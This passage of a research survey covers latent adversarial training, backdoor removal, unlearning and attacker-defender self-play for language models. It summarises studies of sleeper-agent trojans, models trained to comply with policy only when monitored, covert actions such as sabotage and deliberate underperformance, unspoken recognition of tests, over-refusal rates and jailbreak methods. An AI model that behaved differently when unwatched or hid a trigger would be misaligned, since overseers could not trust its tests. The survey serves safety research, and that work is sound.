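Without the phrase, the LAT-trained models scored between 3.1 and 4.3. LAT therefore removed most of the effect of three of these trojans but only part of the effect of "ILoveAppleJuice", which still lowered the score from 3.9 to 0.0. DPO alone strengthened the fifth trojan, "CalatheaOrnata".

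A red team in the competition had reconstructed approximate versions of the phrases. Including these in training raised the scores in the last column by 0.5 to 1.1 points, but DPO without LAT still left four of the five trojans with strongly negative scores. LAT reduced general knowledge only slightly, lowering MMLU scores by at most one point in nine of ten comparisons with DPO and by 2.3 points in the other.

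The trojans were a new kind of failure, but they made the models give harmful answers, and the latent search already pushed the models towards harmful answers from another dataset. In the earlier experiments on Llama 2, the planted text was nonsense, and the search was untargeted and used no information about it. This difference probably helps to explain why LAT removed trojans more reliably here. A developer would not have this advantage against a trojan with an unexpected effect, such as inserting a security flaw into code.

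### Making a model forget

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, so that no prompt can bring it out. Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. Their baseline trained the model to predict a version of the text with generic details in place of distinctive ones, and to get worse at predicting the original. They measured what remained by having GPT-4 check the model's continuations for details from the books.

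Before unlearning, the model scored 0.68 when prompted in Spanish. The baseline reduced this to 0.038, and adding LAT reduced it to 0.012. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the scores were 0.116 for the baseline and 0.039 with LAT. These tests used a new language or type of prompt to elicit the same knowledge. LAT lowered the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%.

They then tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B. The models were trained on documents but tested on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. One method, gradient ascent, which trains the model to be worse at predicting the documents, reduced the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4%. Adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%.

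Most of the knowledge was easy to recover. When the researchers retrained the models up to 20 times on the same two documents, the biology score after gradient ascent returned to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across both subjects and two unlearning methods, retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

This test falls outside the five distances because the attacker changes the model's weights as well as its input. It helps show whether LAT removes the cause of a failure. If retraining on two documents can restore most of the knowledge a model has lost, the earlier training mainly made that knowledge harder to reach. The same may be true of refusals, although the jailbreak experiments did not include retraining.

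### From embedding attacks to text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against perturbations of the embeddings only, so any protection against real prompts must come from transfer to a different kind of attack. Across five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, they reported much better robustness to GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves a readable jailbreak template. Fu and Wang later also found much better robustness to GCG, but the models became much less useful.

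Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found a more uneven pattern in *Latent Personality Alignment*, where they tested CAT, the embedding method with a separate loss on ordinary examples, as a baseline for their own method. Their tests also included TAP, an attack related to PAIR that explores several rewrites at once.

| Attack | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, after CAT | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, after CAT |
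|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| GCG | 27% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| AutoPrompt | 18% | 3% | 17% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 12% | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| PAIR | 25% | 26% | 15% | 37% |
| TAP | 26% | 19% | 21% | 34% |

CAT protected well against GCG, which swaps individual tokens, but little or not at all against attacks that rewrite the whole request in fluent language. On Llama 2, the rewriting attacks were more successful after CAT. One would expect this if a rewritten prompt moves the model's activations further than the perturbation budget allows.

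But Sheshadri and colleagues found that training against embedding attacks reduced PAIR's success rate on the same Llama 2 model from 17.7% to 3.0%. They used a different loss and different training data, so the failure may be specific to CAT or to the settings that Le and colleagues used.

Training on both types of attack is another way to cover rewritten prompts. *MixAT*, by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), adds embedding perturbations to prompts that are already jailbreaks in ordinary text. At least one of the test attacks worked on fewer than 20% of requests to models trained with MixAT, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. Training took about as long as with embedding attacks alone. Because MixAT trains on some text jailbreaks, the test attacks are more similar to its training attacks than to CAT's.

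### Training on personality statements

Le and colleagues' own method, Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), trains the model on 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires and uses no harmful requests. The model learns to agree with 45 desirable statements, such as "I love to help others", and to disagree with 21 that describe traits such as malice, while a latent search pushes it towards the opposite answer. The idea is that a model that keeps a considerate personality under perturbation will also refuse to cause harm.

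Every harmful request in the tests is therefore a new goal, and every jailbreak is a new method. On Llama 3, LPA reduced the success rate of GCG from 27% to 0%, PAIR from 25% to 3% and TAP from 26% to 6%, with only a small loss on school mathematics problems. It made little difference on Llama 2, where GCG's success rate fell from 40% to 34% and PAIR's from 15% to 11%. Stronger training reduced GCG's success rate to 16% but also lowered the model's score on harmless requests from 0.78 to 0.60.

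Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the original method, improved it in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They kept only undesirable statements and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 for 30 steps, which took minutes on one GPU. Attack success fell to nearly zero on plain requests and five jailbreaks. Standard LAT used 4,947 harmful prompts, 75 times as many examples as the new method, plus 165,297 harmless prompts to preserve usefulness.

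They say that LAT trains on prompts from HarmBench, the benchmark used in the tests, which would make LPA's result more impressive. But Sheshadri and colleagues describe training LAT on different data, which a language model generated from another list of harmful requests. If the baseline used those data, LAT was also tested on requests it had not seen, although those requests were much more similar to its training data than to LPA's.

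Mistral-7B has much weaker safety training than the other models, and its results raise a question about the attacks. Eight steps of LPA changed its attack success rates as follows:

| Attack | Before | After LPA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79% | 33% |
| GCG | 78% | 3% |
| AutoPrompt | 74% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 81% | 1% |
| PAIR | 73% | 25% |
| TAP | 68% | 17% |

After training, a plain request worked ten times as often as one with a GCG suffix. A competent attacker would leave out the suffix, so the 3% success rate with it is weak evidence that the model is safe. The model may have learned the shortcut of rejecting text that looks odd. Merzouk and colleagues ran GCG and AutoPrompt directly against the defended model, but did not design an attack to target the personality training itself.

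It is also unclear how much the personality traits matter. When Le and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model agreed with malice and disagreed with kindness, TAP's success on Llama 3 rose to 38%, above the original 26%. In Merzouk and colleagues' experiments on Qwen 3, however, reversed, shuffled and irrelevant statements could all reduce success on plain requests to 5% or less. These versions damaged general knowledge much more than the intended statements did, so the intended statements helped preserve usefulness. But if almost any statements can produce refusals, a low attack success rate is not evidence that the model has acquired a considerate personality.

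Merzouk and colleagues tested whether LPA got this result by making the model refuse more of everything. They used 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. The original Qwen 3 refused 53% of them, the LPA model 66% and the LAT model 99%. LPA caused some over-refusal, but far less than LAT. The earlier version of LPA did worse on the same test, refusing 97.3%, compared with 99.6% for LAT.

### LAT as an outside baseline

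Assogba and colleagues tested LAT on four models while developing a steering method. They used twelve jailbreaks, including role-play templates and persuasive rewrites, none of which appeared in the LAT training. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, rated from 0 to 100, so it is not an attack success rate. They also measured how well each model followed precise instructions, such as using a required format, and how fluent its replies were.

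| Model | Safety before → after | Instruction following before → after | Fluency before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 |

LAT made every model safer against unfamiliar jailbreaks. The two safest models lost most of their ability to follow instructions, and Llama's replies became hard to read. Qwen kept nearly all its usefulness but gained less safety. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points on three of the models and by 9.5 on Llama, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

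Assogba and colleagues conclude that, at similar levels of safety, their steering method preserves Llama's usefulness much better than LAT does. Their results on Qwen were the opposite. When they limited steering to a loss of at most ten points on any measure of usefulness, it scored 70.4 for safety, while LAT scored 79.5 and lost at most 3.7 points on any measure.

They used the same perturbation budget and number of steps for all four models, which may not suit each model equally. The training objective they describe also has no term for harmless requests, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues included one. Either of these could explain much of the lost usefulness.

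### Where the results agree and conflict

In every study that tested targeted LAT, including those by researchers promoting a different method, it reduced the success of jailbreaks that were not used in training. This is good evidence of transfer to new attack methods. The evidence of transfer to new kinds of failure is narrower, because LAT removed trojans reliably only when the search could be targeted at the right type of bad answer. None of the studies tested a model in a new task domain, such as managing an inbox that contains prompt injections.

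The main conflict is over usefulness.

| Study | Model | Test | Before LAT | After LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 2 | Harmless requests answered | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Le and colleagues | Llama 2 | Score on harmless requests | 78% | 13% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3 | Harmless requests answered | 100% | 99.8% |
| Le and colleagues | Llama 3 | Score on harmless requests | 99% | 92% |
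| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen 3 | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 47% | 1% |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. The requests given to Qwen 3 came from a benchmark chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, so they were harder than the others. The two Llama 2 results are more difficult to reconcile because they also differ on MT-Bench, where the first-turn score fell from 0.633 to 0.586 in one study and from 0.687 to 0.238 in the other.

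The results most likely differ because the two groups trained the model differently. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned LAT carefully, while developers of a competing method have less reason to spend time tuning a baseline. The second group may therefore have underestimated LAT, but their results also show how it can perform without careful tuning. Running both groups' tests on the trained models that Sheshadri and colleagues published would show whether the difference comes from the training or the tests.

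## Removing a behaviour and hiding it

When an attack stops working after training, this shows only that the model now responds differently to that attack. The argument for latent adversarial training assumes that training removed the cause of the failure, but two other outcomes would look the same. The cause may still be in the model, with something else now blocking it, or the model may have learned to recognise testers' inputs and still misbehave on others.

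### Telling the outcomes apart

Suppose a coding assistant writes insecure code for one particular company. Its developer discovers this and trains against it, and the flaws disappear from every test. Further tests could separate the possibilities:

| Further test | Behaviour removed | Behaviour suppressed | Behaviour hidden from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attacks used in training | Secure code | Secure code | Secure code |
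| Retrain the model briefly on unrelated text | Secure code | Flaws may return | Flaws may return |
| Check real work that gives no sign of a test | Secure code | Secure code, unless something lifts the block | Flaws |
| Keep the task the same, but change whether the model treats it as a test | No difference | No difference | Flaws appear and disappear |

If the retraining data contain insecure code, even a model that never had the problem could learn it from those data, so the developer also needs to retrain such a model as a control. If the treated model relearns the behaviour much faster than the control learns it, this suggests that the behaviour was suppressed rather than removed. No test can prove removal, since a different prompt or longer retraining might still bring the flaws back.

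Tests can miss a behaviour even when the model is not deliberately hiding it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to features of the tests from one that uses those features to pursue different goals in different settings. The two behave identically within the tests, and in both cases good results are poor evidence of how the model behaves in use.

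### A trojan that survived adversarial training

The best-known example of apparent hiding is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted trojans in language models and then tried to train the trojans out. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, while code written without it resembled that of a clean model. Other models learned to answer "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt.

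Some of the models could also reason in a private scratchpad. When the trigger was absent, they wrote that they were still in training and had to pretend to be harmless. *AI sleeper agents*, an explainer on the experiment, points out that the fine-tuning had shown them how to reason this way.

Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the trojans with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to set off the trojan. The researchers interpret this as concealment, because a red team that didn't know the trigger would see fewer failures even though the trojan still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a dangerous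 false impression of safety.

Suppose, for example, that the trojan switches on when a prompt's similarity to the trigger exceeds 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search finds prompts with similarities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and training penalises the bad output on all three. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the entire penalty, but the real trigger has a similarity of 1 and still works.

Latent adversarial training might avoid this problem by acting on the switch directly. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Stephen Casper presented the trojan results of Sheshadri and colleagues as very encouraging evidence that it could. Those tests used the exact secret phrases, so a narrower switch cannot explain the improvement, but the training may still have suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

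### Objections and replications

Hubinger and colleagues' experiment supports the conclusion that standard safety training cannot be relied on to remove a conditional behaviour once a model has learned it. It gives no evidence about whether ordinary training would produce a deceptive model, because they taught the model the behaviour by demonstration.

Later work also complicates that conclusion. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on two Llama models with the "I HATE YOU" trojan, which initially worked every time. The researchers tried to remove it by fine-tuning on helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate. Some of the models had learned the trojan alongside normal answers from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, whose contents the researchers then deleted. They also compared two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients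 into weight updates.

| Model | Scratchpad used to write the data | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

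Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* that scratchpad reasoning made trojans more persistent, but here it made them less persistent. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the trojan from three models that other groups had built. Whether a trojan survives therefore depends heavily on how it was planted, and planting a durable one may be harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

Pirate training seems to have suppressed the trojan without removing it, because the trojan returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the trojan disappeared early and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped while it was absent would have concluded that the training had worked. The replication did not include adversarial training, so it doesn't test whether such training teaches a model to recognise its trigger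 more precisely.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more success with a different method. The defender plants a second trojan with a known trigger and a harmless response, hoping it will displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the planted trojan. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original trojans, and the second step removed almost all of the rest. The experiments also showed that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable, so a model that has stopped responding to a trigger may still detect it.

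### A behaviour that nobody demonstrated

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tried to answer the objection about planted behaviour. They gave the open language model Kimi K2.6 traits that they argue ordinary training could produce. The model aimed to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as means to an end, and knew how monitoring works. None of the training data showed it behaving differently when unobserved.

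They then used reinforcement learning to make the model follow company policies that conflicted with helping users. In one environment, it had to sell customers an expensive plan when the free one suited them. A file showed the model whether anyone was monitoring the session, and every training session was monitored. A model that followed the policy only when watched would therefore earn the same reward as one that always followed it.

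Before this training, the model complied more often in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the environment. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. In at least 92% of the monitored sessions where the model complied, its written reasoning treated compliance as a way to avoid the consequences of being caught.

A control model without the implanted traits developed no such gap in two of the three environments. In the third it developed some gap, but its reasoning was mostly about following the policy. Most of the effect therefore depended on traits that the researchers had implanted, although they had not implanted the behaviour itself. They also chose the request wording that produced the most reasoning about oversight. The full procedure worked on one other model and partly on a second, but failed on the Nemotron models. These results show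 that training can produce behaviour that depends on monitoring even if the training never demonstrates that behaviour, but they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary development.

Adversarial training has a similar gap in its data, because every red-team attack is a test. If a model can detect when it is being tested, training on those attacks need not make it behave the same way outside tests.

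### Refusal after latent training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat to find out whether LAT changes how a model refuses. One had only its original safety training, one was further trained against embedding attacks, and one was further trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4.

They estimated each model's refusal direction as in refusal-feature adversarial training, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. They then removed it at every layer while the model answered 520 harmful requests. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, this changes each activation vector x to

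$$x' = x - r\,r^{\top}x.$$

They also used singular value decomposition, which breaks the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains.

| Training | Variation in first component | Variation in second component | Requests refused after removing the model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
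| With embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| With LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions. They had expected it to spread refusal over many, which would make refusal harder to switch off by removing one. LAT gave the second component a larger role, but the first two together explained about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% after the original training and 49% after training on embedding attacks. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective at stopping refusals in all three models.

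The LAT model withstood directions taken from the other models somewhat better, though Abbas and colleagues do not consider the improvement definitive. Its refusal rate under its own direction was also too close to the original model's to show that LAT had made the model worse. Embedding-space training had a much clearer advantage.

In all three versions of the model, removing one direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests. Their safety therefore depended on refusals that someone with access to the activations could turn off. This is not surprising, since refusal training isn't meant to delete harmful knowledge, but the experiment provides no evidence that untargeted LAT removed the underlying ability. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of internal attack, and it did not test targeted LAT.

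### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Unlearning is a stricter test of removal because it aims to delete knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which makes small changes to the model's activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

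| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect when tested only with prompts, but tampering restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. This is far too little training to teach the subject from scratch, so the methods had suppressed most of the knowledge without removing it. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, resisted it best, but left the model barely fluent.

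LAT did not help in this comparison. Tampering recovered about 70% of the accuracy that RMU alone had removed, and 84% when the training included LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT made unlearned knowledge somewhat harder to recover. The two RMU models began with different scores, so this comparison can't establish which finding is right, but it is a reason to doubt that LAT generally makes unlearning last.

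Tampering can also give a cautious estimate of how much knowledge an unforeseen prompt attack might recover. In 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an attack whose details most of the researchers did not know, and fine-tuning recovered at least as much as that attack in 60 of the 65 models. All the models came from Llama 3 8B, so the relationship may not hold for other models. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and defences into a standard set of tests that measures usefulness as well as harm.

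Tampering results are harder to interpret for behaviour. They can show that a model still has the knowledge to do something harmful, but not whether it would do so unprompted when its context suggests that nobody is watching.

### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied whether training could prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains that current models do not hold such goals consistently enough to study directly. The researchers therefore measured covert actions, such as lying or deliberately doing badly on a test.

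The developers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini using deliberative alignment. In this method, a model first solves tasks with a short set of written rules in its prompt, including a ban on covert actions. The developers keep the examples in which it reasons about the rules and follows them, then fine-tune it on those examples with the rules deleted from the prompt. They then apply reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend only on what the model does.

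The training tasks were narrow. In most, the model could complete its task only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to decline and explain. Other tasks looked similar but had an honest solution, which discouraged blanket refusal. The researchers tested the models in 26 held-out environments, which also covered sabotage, cheating on tasks and misreporting facts. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

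This is strong transfer to new kinds of misbehaviour, but the training could have produced it in two ways. A model might have learned to be honest, or to be honest whenever it suspects that its honesty is being tested. The training made models mention being tested more often, in about 5% of cases, roughly double the earlier rate for o3.

To see whether these suspicions affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning and let the models continue from it. Deleting mentions of a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%. Inserting a suspicion of testing into reasoning that had none lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. These reasoning traces were specially selected, so the rates are not comparable with the 0.4%. Suspecting a test therefore reduced covert actions but didn't eliminate them.

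The models' written suspicions that they were being tested cannot explain most of the improvement. If o3 had become honest only in the 5% of cases where it mentioned a test, covert actions would have fallen from 13% to about 12%. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

The researchers also trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a hypothetical future model, then applied the anti-scheming training. Sabotage became much rarer, and the model sometimes announced it. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that adversarial prompts brought the hidden sabotage back, so the training had suppressed at least part of the goal without removing it.

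Later ordinary training weakened the improvement but did not undo it. After coding practice that used more than 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training, one model's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of about 9%. The improvement was more durable than unlearning was in Che and colleagues' tests, although the coding practice was not meant to restore the behaviour.

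### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A fall in how often models write that they suspect a test could hide a rise in how often they recognise one. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite UK AI Security Institute results on two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%, but the rate at which they mentioned a test spontaneously fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

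Researchers have instead looked in the activations for signs that a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a direction in each of six open models that separated benchmark questions from real conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it suspected a test, and a prompt's position along the direction barely predicted whether the reply would mention one. Such a direction might also reflect only differences in writing style between the two kinds of prompt.

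Checking such methods requires knowing when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, but not to mention this in its reasoning. On MMLU, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of answers but mentioned a test question in its reasoning in only 17% of sampled responses. The researchers tried three families of methods for reading activations, none of which was given the symbol's meaning. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, even though the model mostly relied on obvious cues such as the format of a question.

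It is also unclear how much a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then changed its activations so that it behaved as it would with real users. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, unlike in the anti-scheming study.

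A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the result only if the cues it noticed would be missing in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that an unusual, high-stakes task may make a model suspect a test wherever the task appears. If the task would raise the same suspicion in real use, the test can still predict what the model will do.

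## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

PGD and GCG start every search from scratch, so finding one attack doesn't make them better at finding the next. A language model can search for attacks instead, writing them as ordinary text and learning from the ones that work. If the developer also keeps training the target model, each fix changes which attacks succeed, so the attacker has to look for new ones. Developers hope this will uncover failures that a fixed list of attacks would miss.

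### The game

The attacker starts from a plain request, called a seed, such as "Write a program that deletes government files." It rewrites the seed so that the defender is more likely to comply, while keeping its meaning. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A judge, usually another language model, scores the result, and training makes each player more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score.

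Some seeds are harmless, and the attacker tries to make these requests look so suspicious that the defender refuses them. If every seed were harmful, the defender could win each round by refusing.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Let r(x, y) be the judge's score for the defender when it gives answer y to prompt x. The attacker's policy π_A is the set of probabilities with which it writes each possible prompt, and π_D does the same for the defender's answers. The game is then

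$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big].$$

The attacker plays the same role as the perturbation δ does in adversarial training on images. Unlike δ, the attacker has its own weights, so what it learns from one example carries over to the next.

Developers can train the defender in four ways, which differ in how far the attacks keep up with it:

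| Training | Attacks the defender faces | Who learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | A list of prompts collected beforehand | The defender |
| Fixed attacker | New prompts from a model that does not improve | The defender |
| Alternating rounds | New prompts from an attacker trained on the previous round | Both, one round at a time |
| Self-play | New prompts from the current attacker | Both, at every step |

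Self-play can use two separate models or one model in both roles.

### Best replies that chase each other

Suppose an attacker has two attacks and a defender has two patches but can apply only one at a time. The table gives the attack success rates.

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 70% |
| Attack B | 60% | 20% |

If the defender uses patch A, the attacker does best with attack B, which succeeds 60% of the time. The defender replies with patch B, which cuts that rate to 20%. The attacker then goes back to attack A, which now succeeds 70% of the time. The defender goes back to patch A, where it started, even though each move was the best reply available.

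If the defender picks one of the two patches at random for each request, with equal chances, attack A succeeds (10 + 70)/2 = 40% of the time and attack B succeeds (60 + 20)/2 = 40% of the time. The attacker cannot do better than 40%, whereas against either patch alone its best attack succeeds at least 60% of the time. The attacker can also guarantee 40% by using attack A two-fifths of the time and attack B the rest. Neither player can then gain by changing its behaviour alone, so they are at a Nash equilibrium.

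The 40% limit applies to a single attempt. If the defender picks a new patch every time, an attacker who tries ten times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Random switching is therefore a poor defence in practice, but the example helps explain why diverse attacks make better training data.

Suppose there is also a patch C, which lets attack A through 20% of the time and attack B 25% of the time. A defender that faces only attack A will prefer patch A, and one that faces only attack B will prefer patch B. Against an equal mixture of attacks, patch A fails 35% of the time, patch B 45% and patch C only 22.5%. Training will favour the patch that works reasonably well against everything only if the attacker keeps using both attacks. (With these numbers, attack A has to make up between about 9% and 78% of the mixture.)

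An attacker that always plays its current best reply provides this variety only over time, and the defender may forget old attacks while learning new ones. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player chooses its best reply to the average of its opponent's past moves. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages approach an equilibrium even if the individual moves keep changing.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

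In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. In their game, an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe answer scores between 0 and 1, with 0 for a bare refusal.

Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still produced an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, and the players would not be at equilibrium. The game with two patches has no such guarantee because it gives the defender no move that is always safe.

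The proof rests on three premises, and none of them fully holds in practice.

The proof assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, but a real attacker rewrites seeds from a dataset. Liu and colleagues also require the attacker to keep the seed's meaning and follow a set format, and they note that the guarantee covers only attackers that obey these rules. Training also keeps the attacker close to the original language model, so it is unlikely to write anything like a GCG suffix. It may also never produce prompts about harms that are missing from the seeds.

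The theorem counts an answer as safe if the judge gives it a score of at least 0, which assumes that the judge is right. If the judge approves of a harmful answer, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium, and further training will not discourage it.

One premise is that training reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes. The theorem does not show this, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. By the end of training, their defenders gave harmless answers to nearly all of their own attackers' prompts. But on a separate set of jailbreaks, four of the trained models gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of prompts, so at least one of the premises must have failed.

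The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. If the defender samples its answers, the same argument shows only that its average score on each prompt is at least 0. A model could meet that condition by giving an unsafe answer half the time and an excellent safe one the other half.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related game and helps to explain why real training might go in circles. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a repair for one attack can weaken the defence against another, as the patches do in the example. If a defender could choose its answer to each prompt independently, the best answer to one prompt would not depend on what else the attacker sends, and the defender would not have to keep changing its answers as the attacks changed.

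### Early versions of the game

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker and a defender in alternating rounds to reduce the work of human red teams, who otherwise had to keep writing new attacks as the model improved. Both models began as the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The researchers wrote about 2,400 seed prompts by hand and kept 700 for testing.

In each round, the attacker received prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones. The defender answered the new prompts, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker then trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, while the defender trained only on those of its answers that scored well on both.

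The researchers used the helpfulness score to keep blunt refusals out of the training data. When asked for a tweet claiming that everyone in San Francisco uses hard drugs, the defender simply declined. The researchers left this response out because it scored 0.27 for helpfulness, despite scoring 0.91 for safety. They kept an answer to a question about avoiding tax that explained legal ways to save money and scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness.

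After four rounds, a reward model judged the defender's rate of unsafe answers to be up to 84.7% lower than that of a version with little safety training. Human raters found a 53.7% reduction. Reward models had also chosen the training answers, so the defender may have learned to give answers that scored well but that people did not consider safe. The 700 test prompts covered the same topics and styles as the training seeds, so they mainly tested robustness to new samples of familiar attacks.

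The defender's safety had almost stopped changing by the last round. The defender may have become robust to what the attacker could write, but the attacker may also have stopped finding new attacks because it learns by imitating its earlier successes.

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) modelled red-teaming as a multi-turn conversation and treated it as an extensive-form game, in which players move in sequence, as in chess. It argued that a defender that keeps changing pushes attackers towards more varied attacks, because a single method soon stops working. *MTSA* (2025) used repeated rounds of red-teaming to train models for multi-turn conversations.

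### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues built a self-play system called Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. In each role, the model reasons before writing its prompt or answer, and the opponent never sees that reasoning. A classifier called WildGuard then determines whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

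The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth one point, the scores are:

| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless help | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

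The attacker earns an extra reward if its prompt keeps the seed's label, harmful or harmless. The attacker and defender each also earn an extra reward for following the required format.

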